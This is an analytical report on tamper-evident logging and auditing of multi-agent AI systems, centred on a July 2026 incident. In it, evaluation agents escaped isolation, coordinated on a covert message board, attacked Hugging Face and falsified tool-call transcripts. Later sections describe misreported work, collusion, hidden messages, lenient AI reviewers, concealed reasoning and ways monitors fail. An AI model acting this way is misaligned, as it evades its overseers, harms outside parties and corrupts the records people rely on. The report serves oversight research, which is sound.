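Suppose the bank statement shows C's €900 payment, and the firm wants to know who sent it and what else is missing. Its investigators have the shared log, the gateway's record, some signed heads and the harnesses' files. C or its harness may have falsified some of these, so the investigators must first establish which records they can trust.

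### Five steps, in order

1. Preserve the evidence. Collect signed heads from the witnesses, the auditor and the other agents' harnesses, and ask the bank to keep its records. Then copy the log, the gateway's record and the harnesses' files to storage that no agent can reach. Have an outside party time-stamp a hash of every copy, so that nobody can later accuse the investigators of changing it.
2. Check consistency. Recompute the log's root from the copied entries and test it against every head. Mark all entries newer than the last head held outside the firm as unprotected.
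3. Reconcile the log with each independent record, in both directions and counting repeats.
4. Label each finding with the party that wrote its evidence and everyone who could have altered that evidence before the investigators copied it.
5. Decide, using a rule that the investigators fixed before they read the records.

Investigators check the log's consistency before reconciling it with the gateway's record because a keeper that has seen that record can rewrite the log to match it. The labels matter because findings from one incident usually vary widely in strength. The bank's statement shows that €900 left the account, and the gateway's record shows whose credentials were used to send the request. But if only C's harness recorded why C made the payment, the explanation is no more reliable than that harness.

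### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao gives a decision rule for the last step and illustrates it with the invented firm whose document agent sends emails. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check this claim because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or any records. Zhao narrows it to the claim that, in March, a signed-in person approved every email with an attachment before the agent sent it outside the firm, and that each approval included the recipient and the attachment's hash.

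Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. There are three possible verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one email broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: the records show that they cover every relevant email, and each one followed the policy.
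- Undecidable: anything else. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

One email in the example passes because the server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment hash. A second email has only a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and the server's complete log contains no approval for it. That email contradicts the claim about March, even if a person approved all the others.

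For a third email, the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. The approval may have existed, so it would be wrong to report a violation, and the verdict is undecidable. The lost log is a separate finding. The fourth email, which is missing from the agent's log, is also undecidable because nothing shows who sent it.

The verdict on the second email depends partly on Zhao's assumption that agents never invent entries. The gateway's record shows that someone sent that email, but only the agent's log identifies the agent as the sender. If the agent may be lying, the gateway should also record which program sent each email.

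### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. Some tasks were impossible by accident. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages for each other on a server that supplied their software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

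Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its investigation had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

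This is a good example of reconciliation. Two companies investigated separately, and both found the credentials, the account and the server name in their evidence. An agent that falsified its own transcript could not have removed those traces from Hugging Face's records.

### What the investigators received

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they couldn't query the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

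The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, the records of individual agents' reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced a random sample of messages, they could identify the sender of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of such messages.

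For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for the message board's name. Some were already in the first set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300. The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages and the likely source of six more. They conclude that the agents in the set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts include a bit over 90 per cent of it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of messages with an exact match is about 86 to 97 per cent.

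Most transcripts had small gaps. Some ended early, and others lost a stretch of activity when an agent's working environment reset to an earlier state. One agent sent two of the 100 messages during a stretch that a reset later erased from its transcript. The messages remained on the board, and the agent later reasoned about finding messages it didn't remember sending.

This test runs only from the board to the transcripts, so it can't reveal an action missing from the transcripts if that action left no message on the board. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Tracing a random sample of those actions from Hugging Face's record to the transcripts would have tested the part of the agents' activity that mattered most to Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators report doing so.

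The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the individual times within the available time and computing budget. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The hidden times also came disproportionately from stretches with many known times. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and these agreed with the estimates to within a few minutes.

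These estimates are good enough to show how the attack developed over several days, but less suitable for deciding which of two agents acted first within the same minute. Many of the known times also came from tool results, which some agents had learned to falsify. The investigators discarded times that didn't fit the rest of a transcript, but a small, plausible change could have passed that check.

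### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7 per cent, contained falsified tool calls. Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases they already knew about. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but they can't rule them out, since a successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

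At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's set-up had no such check. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving humans. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but a tool call falsified to fool a scorer also misleads a human investigator.

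Agents also tried to change earlier parts of their transcripts. The investigators found no successful attempt up to 13 July, but agents broke further into OpenAI's systems after that date.

The copy of the message board, which OpenAI made on 20 July, has a similar weakness. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the board, because the attempts they saw failed and the agents had little reason to alter it. Their main reservation is that by 19 July agents had administrator rights on the systems that ran the package server. But OpenAI's timeline shows agents using administrator access to the package server itself on the morning of 13 July, so the board may have been exposed for parts of the week before OpenAI copied it.

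### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' finding of 96 falsified transcripts, but the two may refer to different logs. OpenAI's statement comes from a passage mainly about how the models behaved in training, and its graders and monitors may read a different record from the one the investigators received. If OpenAI meant these same transcripts, the investigators' finding contradicts its statement. OpenAI could resolve this by saying which logs it meant.

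The accounts also disagree on some details:

- OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt server's board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board's first message to about 23:00. They also say that its founder had learned to create entries there seven hours before it wrote that message, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry.
- On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. Wijk and colleagues say there were two, and OpenAI says 14. Both put the discovery at about 09:40, so they almost certainly mean the same event.
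- Hugging Face's timeline, as Dubach summarises it, has agents running a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI lists the first code execution on such a machine at 08:30 and confirmed full control at 11:34. If all three times refer to the same machine, Hugging Face's evidence contradicts OpenAI's claim about which came first. OpenAI's own list makes the earlier time plausible, because instructions for attacking the machine were on the board by 03:32.

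A more important disagreement is about motive. OpenAI says that the agents wanted to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 per cent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

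The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis because the transcripts were far too long for people to read. The same model powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and say they can't rule out that it lied to them. A finding about motive therefore depends on what an agent wrote about itself and on how GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted it. I would give such a finding much less weight than the credentials that appeared in both companies' records.

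Applying Zhao's verdicts to five claims about the incident gives mixed results. The first claim is only that something happened, so well-matched evidence of one case is enough to support it.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence, or the record that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Supported | Matching traces in the two companies' separate evidence |
| No agent falsified a tool call in the transcripts | Contradicted | At least 96 transcripts, which OpenAI's systems wrote partly from output that agents could alter |
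| The transcripts contain all activity on the board | Contradicted | Messages on the board with no matching action in any transcript |
| All falsification was small in scale | Undecidable | Missing: a record of the commands that actually ran, kept where no agent could alter it |
| Nobody altered the board before OpenAI copied it | Undecidable | Missing: an outside copy or hash of the board from before 13 July |

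### Agents that signed their messages

Anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Shortly afterwards, an agent coordinating others posted a public key and began signing its messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages. That is under 1 per cent of the roughly 63,000 messages in the copy of the board, but signing began only on the last day the investigators examined.

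Signing messages helped the agents tell which instructions to wait, proceed or stop were genuine. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so the protection was uneven. But the technique was sound, and it helped an unauthorised group coordinate better. An operator can't tell from valid signatures whether the agents were allowed to do what they discussed.

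The signatures are also of limited use to investigators. An agent with administrator access could delete a signed message, or replace both the message and the public key, since the keys were on the same board. Investigators would need a copy of each key from elsewhere, such as the transcript of another agent that had read it earlier.

### What signed records outside the agents' reach would have settled

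OpenAI could have protected its own records in a similar way. A recorder that no agent could reach would number, time-stamp and sign every tool call, link the entries in a hash chain, and send regular heads to an outside witness. The case for this is strong, and it would have closed several of the gaps:

- The investigators would have had a time for every action and no need to estimate any.
- Entries already sent to the recorder would have survived resets, and a break in the numbering would have revealed any that got lost later.
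- Hourly hashes of the message board, held by an outsider, would have shown whether anyone changed or deleted old messages before 20 July.
- Heads from before the investigation would have let the investigators check that OpenAI had not edited the transcripts. As it was, they had OpenAI's word and saw no sign of editing.
- A numbered list of all runs would have shown at the first visit how small a part of the evidence the 285 transcripts were.

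Falsified tool calls are a harder case because the entries were already false when the system stored them. As far as the investigators could tell, no agent changed an entry afterward, so if OpenAI had only signed and chained the existing transcripts, all 96 would have passed verification. To expose the false entries, the recorder would have to observe, from a place the agent could not control, which command ran and what it returned, like the outside ledger that Dai and colleagues built.

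Signatures would have left other gaps. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, where OpenAI had no recorder. Signatures could not have shown what the agents wanted, or reduced millions of words of transcript to an amount people could read. They also would not have extended the period that OpenAI let the investigators examine, or limited what OpenAI could remove from their report.

Better records also would not have helped much if nobody acted on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and signing the alert would hardly have changed that advice. Agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

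## What a sound log leaves undetected when agents are misaligned

Misaligned agents pursue ends the firm did not intend and may hide that they do. If A, B and C are misaligned, they can do a good deal of harm without causing any check on the log to fail, even when every entry is intact, all readers see the same history, and independent witnesses have countersigned the latest head.

### True records of false statements

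If agent B falsely reports that the firm owes €4,200, the report passes every check, because the hash covers the message's text and not the invoices. A false test result or an invented reason for choosing a supplier also passes.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the misaligned episodes. The figure doesn't show how often reports in general are false, because it covers only misaligned episodes. The paper also quotes Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 can repeat claims from the agents it delegates to without checking them. In a log, this can look like confirmation. If B misstates the total and A repeats it, a reader sees two agents giving the same figure, although only B read the invoices.

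The partial remedy is to compare each statement with the recorded actions. *AgentSWE* (2026) did this for coding agents whose task was to build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program file that differed from every version it had run. A gateway can expose this kind of claim by recording the hashes of the file used in each test and the file the agent delivered. This works only if the gateway captured the test itself and somebody compares the hashes.

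A sound log also may not reveal that an agent's claim is unsupported. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 339 claims, of which 45 misreport an observation such as an action, a quantity or the result of a check. One example outside those 45 is a plugin test that succeeded but did not show that the whole program would start. Every log entry about that test would be true, and a reader would need to know the software to see that the test was too narrow.

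An agent's reasons are even harder to verify. If A writes that it chose a supplier for its low price, an auditor can check the price but not whether it was A's reason. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agent runs, limits its guarantee to observable execution and excludes what the model "thought". Sardianos and colleagues keep agents' explanations in the record but never count them as evidence of a cause. This seems right, since a misaligned agent has a strong incentive to write a convincing explanation.

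### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Suppose B may edit supplier records, A may approve invoices and C may pay them. B changes a supplier's bank account number, A approves a genuine invoice from that supplier, and C pays it. The money goes to the wrong account, even though each agent had permission for its action. The log proves that the three actions happened in that order, but none of them breaks the firm's rules, which apply to one action at a time.

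A rule about sequences of actions would catch this. For example, the gateway could require a person to approve the first payment to any changed account. Such a rule works only if someone foresaw the pattern and the log entries include the account number, which they often don't. Zhao points out that a current internet draft on agent authorisation lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not details such as its recipient. Other rules depend on meaning, such as a rule that an agent must not disclose anything that identifies a person. Zhao says records of this kind can't determine whether an agent followed those rules.

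Agents can also spread a harmful act so widely that no single agent seems to have caused it. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering. Under the usual test, an agent caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If A, B and C all stand ready to leak the same file, removing any one of them would not prevent the leak, so none of them counts as a cause.

Their remedy is to compare the effect of removing agents singly with the effect of removing them all. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that suppressing a set of agents $S$ prevents the harm, and $N$ the whole group. Then

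$$\rho = \frac{v(N) - \sum_{a \in N} v(\{a\})}{v(N)}.$$

For the three would-be leakers, $v(N)$ is 1 and each $v(\{a\})$ is 0, so $\rho = 1$. For the payment to the wrong account, stopping any one of the three agents would have prevented the loss, so each $v(\{a\})$ is also 1 and $\rho = (1-3)/1 = -2$. A value near 1 therefore suggests that the group is responsible and does not clear its members.

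To estimate $v$, investigators have to replay the incident many times with agents removed, which is hard with language models for the same reasons as ordinary replay. Nobody has calibrated the measure, and a firm that runs spare agents in case one breaks down would get a high value without any wrongdoing.

### Communication the log does not hold

Hashes protect only what reaches the log. If A and C agree on something through a channel without a recorder, they create no entry and leave no gap in the numbering. The firm can reduce this risk by blocking every connection that doesn't pass through a recorder, but only if it knows about all of its connections. OpenAI evidently did not in July 2026, since the investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages.

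Agents may also hide meaning in messages that the log records. Such a message looks like ordinary business, and a valid hash shows only that nobody has changed its wording. One defence is to restrict what agents can write. If C can report a payment's status only by picking one of 16 fixed options, the content of each report can carry at most four bits of hidden information, whereas a free paragraph can carry far more. Agents that plan and write code need free text, though, so this defence suits payments better than most other work.

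It also helps to keep the full messages and not just their hashes, because someone who learns next year how two agents were communicating can then reread this year's traffic. Sardianos and colleagues would record every message between agents, whether or not it looks important, so that investigators can at least see that A contacted C shortly before C changed its behaviour. That contact may raise suspicion, but investigators still wouldn't know from it what the message meant.

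### Collusion by every party to an action

An independent record helps only if somebody independent took part. If C buys a service from a company that colludes with it, the two can put genuine signatures on a receipt for work that never took place, or leave a real deal unrecorded by signing nothing. Figuera writes that Sello, the protocol in which services sign receipts for agents' calls, assumes at least one service is honest and can't detect what all the services fabricate together.

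Adding more parties, such as a bank and a courier, makes full collusion less likely, but only if they decide independently. If one company owns them all, or the same model runs them all, most of the benefit disappears, as it does when voting agents have correlated faults.

Some evidence may survive outside the records. A stock count can show that goods never arrived, and a customer who lost money may complain. An action that affects nobody outside the colluding group leaves no such evidence.

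### A compromised recorder

An agent or intruder that takes over the recorder can write false entries with the correct key, and witnesses will countersign them because the entries extend the log properly. Heads that outsiders already hold still protect the entries made before the takeover. But issuing heads frequently doesn't shorten the period of false entries, which lasts until somebody notices the takeover.

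Stolen keys cause the same trouble, but here the log can limit the damage. A thief with a service's key can put any date on a receipt but can't choose when the log adds it to the tree. Figuera therefore judges a receipt by the date it entered the log. Suppose a thief steals a bank's key on 3 March and the bank revokes it with effect from 5 March. If the thief publishes a receipt on 10 March and dates it 1 February, owners reject it because it entered the log after the revocation. They would still accept a forgery that entered on 4 March. The rule also assumes that the log's keeper and witnesses are honest about time.

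An operator can do harm by withholding the log's contents, without forging anything. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, a published root proves that a commitment exists, but it doesn't give an auditor the entries or the keys to decrypt them. The firm should therefore leave an encrypted copy with an outside party and agree beforehand who may decrypt it.

### Remote attestation of the recorder

Remote attestation is the main technical answer to the question of whether the recorder is running the right program. It relies on a chip that holds a signing key which software should be unable to read. In outline:

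1. When the recorder starts, the hardware computes a hash of its program, called a measurement.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the measurement together with that number.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program the firm says it runs.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, adds the hash of the recorded outcome to what the chip signs, so nobody can later attach a different outcome to the same statement. In a trial, Sokolov's checker accepted a genuine record, flagged one made after the measurement of the AI model had changed, and rejected a replayed statement and a forged outcome. The trial used an emulated chip and tested only one case of each kind, so it shows that the protocol can work but not how well real hardware resists attack.

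The measurement describes the program at launch. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one such technology, lists what a valid report leaves unproved, including whether the code is correct and whether anyone has compromised it since it started. If C finds a bug in the recorder an hour after launch and takes control, the measurement stays the same.

A program can also run exactly as promised and still do its job badly. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a safety filter. Their checks caught every simulated change to the filter, the signed statement or the reply. Yet one of the filters they used, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54 per cent of unsafe content in their test. They warn against advertising such attestation as proof of safety. They also point out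 that the agent must not be able to run commands inside the protected area, which is a good reason to keep the recorder and the agent apart. The protected version took about a third longer on average. The server it needed cost $0.19 an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one but still affordable for a firm that moves money.

Unless the recorder observed an outcome itself, binding that outcome into a chip's signature can't show that it occurred. If B's harness reports "all pass" for a test that failed, the chip will bind the false result just as it would a true one. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) acknowledges that a genuine chip signature doesn't show whether the recorded outcome occurred, but its claim that binding the outcome into the signature solves this problem goes further than the evidence allows. The software that checks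 the chip's statements can also have gaps, as the paper's title indicates.

The hardware can also be compromised. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines with equipment that cost under $1,000, and could then sign false statements about any program. They needed physical access, and Intel and AMD do not count such attacks among those their products protect against. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) adds that the machine's owner would have to be actively malicious, because an intruder who controlled only its software could not carry out the attack. This should somewhat reassure a firm worried about its agents, but it doesn't help an auditor who suspects the firm itself.

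Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposes a certificate that shows which organisation manages each chip and takes about five milliseconds to check. The auditor must then trust that organisation to guard its machines, so a certificate from the firm itself would add no protection if the firm is dishonest. Guarding the building would not stop the attack reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which uses only software to extract the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first processors with this protection.

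Sokolov fairly concludes that attestation moves the question of trust but does not resolve it. Attestation is decent evidence that nobody swapped the recorder's program before it started if the recorder runs on a recent chip in somebody else's data centre. An auditor who distrusts the firm should give it little weight if the machine is in the firm's own server room.

### AI reviewers that share the agents' leanings

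Few firms can afford to have people read every entry, so many will use a language model instead. The log can prove which model approved an entry, but not that the approval was sound.

Models seem to judge their own work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or after producing them in the same one. In a fresh conversation, the models rated working code above faulty code 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent when a model rated its code in the same reply that produced it. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve insecure code after writing it themselves. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Longer reasoning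 didn't reliably help.

All of this can happen without the models plotting anything. Telling a model that it had written the code did little by itself to change how it judged the code. The effect came mainly from presenting the code as the model's own turn in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just written the code. A firm that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of examples, rather than on code the reviewer has just written, will therefore overrate it.

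Agents that can choose their reviewer may choose a lenient one. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most models preferred an AI monitor to a human one, and one model explained that this would avoid delay and spare people the work. Given four monitors to choose from, the models mostly picked the most lenient, whether that was the AI or a junior human, and rarely picked a stricter person. Their stated reasons didn't match their choices, which is one more reason to distrust the explanations agents enter in a log.

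The firm should choose the reviewer, use a different model from the agents', and start each review in a fresh conversation. This assumes that the two models don't share a weakness. It can work well when the violation is plain. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats. Review is less reliable when the wrongdoing is subtle, and people aren't a safe substitute for models in those cases. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors with full records of the work recognised sabotage hardly better than chance.

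### Detection after the harm

A log can prove an action only after it has happened. If C sends the firm's money abroad at 14:05 and an auditor finds the entry at 15:00, the entry fully proves the transfer, but the money may already be gone.

Limits enforced by the gateway keep such losses bounded. If C can pay out at most $r$ euros per hour, checks take place every $d$ hours, and it takes $s$ hours to examine the entries and stop C, the loss is at most

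$$r\,(d+s).$$

With a limit of €5,000 per hour, hourly checks and half an hour to respond, the bound is €7,500. The firm can lower it by checking more often or by holding payments for a day before sending them. Both the limit and the bound assume that C can pay only through the gateway.

No comparable limit exists for secrets, since one file may be all that matters. *Two-Way Confidential VMs* concedes that nobody can revoke data once an authorised participant has received it. The check must therefore come before the action. Sardianos and colleagues would hold suspicious actions until a person has countersigned them. Zhao cautions that asking people to approve each action separately may lead them to trust the machine's proposals without looking, and prefers one approval for a batch that names each recipient and file. In either case, the record shows that a person approved the actions but doesn't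 show whether they understood them.

### More entries than anyone can read

A Merkle tree handles a million entries as easily as eight, but a log that long is much harder to read. Misaligned agents could hide one harmful action among many harmless ones, and ordinary work may generate enough entries to hide it even if no agent planned to.

Random sampling finds habits much better than single acts. If $k$ of $M$ entries are harmful and an auditor reads $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

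$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right)^{n}.$$

An auditor who reads 1,000 of 100,000 entries has a 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful one if there are 300, but only a 1 per cent chance if there is just one. It is better to read every entry of the most dangerous kinds, such as payments to new accounts, and to sample the rest. This assumes the harm lies in the kinds the firm picked.

Automatic monitors can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose ten of 100,000 actions in a day are harmful, and a monitor catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. The staff receive about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. After a week, they may well stop checking. Sardianos and colleagues expect their own alarm for spread-out actions to either overwhelm the staff or never go off if nobody has calibrated it. Capping how many actions each agent may take per hour reduces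 the number of alarms, but it also slows down busy honest agents.

### Logs that help agents misbehave together

Letting agents read the log is useful because C can see there that A has withdrawn an approval. But it also lets agents learn what others got away with. In the team experiments of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents found both a working cheat and a sign that the group allowed it in the shared record of teammates' code.

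Correcting the record afterwards only partly deterred copying. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat cut the share of agents that copied it from 96 to 68 per cent. The AI reviewer that approved one cheat in 172 was little better as a deterrent, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing an earlier cheat, which the reviewer had nearly always rejected. The next agent might therefore learn how to commit a violation from an investigator's note flagging it in the log.

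Warnings from honest agents did more to reduce cheating, if they came early and in the right place. A warning in the team chat cut cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. In a separate experiment, a note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record made almost no difference. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents still cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the same cheat had no label.

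The habit of cheating persisted mostly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat. All of these tasks were programming problems, so agents that handle payments might behave differently.

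If all agents can read and write free text in a log, they can also use it to message each other. For most purposes they don't need that access. They can compare signed heads without seeing any entries, and C can learn from the gateway whether an approval still stands. The firm would be better off giving agents only these capabilities and a separate way to send warnings to a person. Agents would then have fewer chances to notice each other's misconduct, but that seems acceptable given how readily most of these models copied each other.

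### When a log still deters, narrows lies and supports attribution

No system of evidence catches everything, but the firm and its staff will generally behave better if they know their actions leave a trace. A company that shows its auditor a false history risks its reputation and a lawsuit, and two conflicting signed heads are hard to explain away.

Deterrence is less certain with agents. A log can deter an agent only if the agent expects someone to read it, cares about the consequences, and would find hiding the act at least as hard as giving it up. In July 2026, agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts tried to falsify them instead of giving up cheating. An agent that stops existing when its task ends may also have little to lose.

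Training agents on what the log reveals could even make their misbehavior harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* cites earlier work in which developers rewarded a model for passing a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning its intention to cheat in its reasoning. Penalizing only the final actions can also lead to concealment. A firm that wants its log to remain good evidence should keep some of its checks out of training.

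There is a stronger case that a log limits the lies an agent can tell. B could otherwise give any account it likes, but with a log its account has to fit the gateway's record, the bank's statement and whatever A and C have signed. As Zhao's proofs show, one payment missing from a complete record of approvals refutes the claim that a person approved every payment, so a liar has to get every detail right. This holds as long as an independent record exists and someone compares the accounts.

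Attribution holds under narrower conditions. A signature ties an entry to a harness, and through it to an agent, only if each agent has its own harness and no agent can access the keys. Before naming the person or company responsible, Sardianos and colleagues also require support from independent recorders in separate organisations and evidence that the act caused the harm. This standard is demanding, but a lower one would let a clever agent or a careless operator shift the blame to somebody else.

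The table gives the state of each threat when the log is sound and the firm has taken the measures above.

| Threat | State | What that depends on, or what remains |
|---|---|---|
| False account of a recorded action | Closed | An independent recorder saw the action, and someone compares |
| False reason or poor judgement | Open | Auditors can check only the facts that an agent cites |
| Permitted actions that together do harm | Narrowed | Someone foresaw the pattern, and entries hold enough detail |
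| Communication outside recorded channels | Narrowed | The operator knows and blocks every other exit |
| Meaning hidden in ordinary messages | Open | Fixed options leave less room, but most agents need free text |
| Collusion by every party to an action | Open | More independent parties make it less likely |
| Changes to entries made before a takeover of the recorder | Closed | An outsider holds a head that covers them |
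| False entries after a takeover or key theft | Narrowed | Someone notices soon; attestation covers only the program at launch, and relies on the chip, its maker and its host |
| Lenient AI reviewers | Narrowed | The reviewer is a different model in a fresh conversation, and the violation is plain |
| Payments made before anyone checks | Narrowed | The gateway enforces a limit on every payment |
| Secrets leaked before anyone checks | Open | Only a check before the action helps |
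| Too many entries to read | Narrowed | The harm lies in the kinds of entry that people read in full |
| Cheating that spreads through the log | Closed | Agents can't read each other's entries, though they may still learn from messages |
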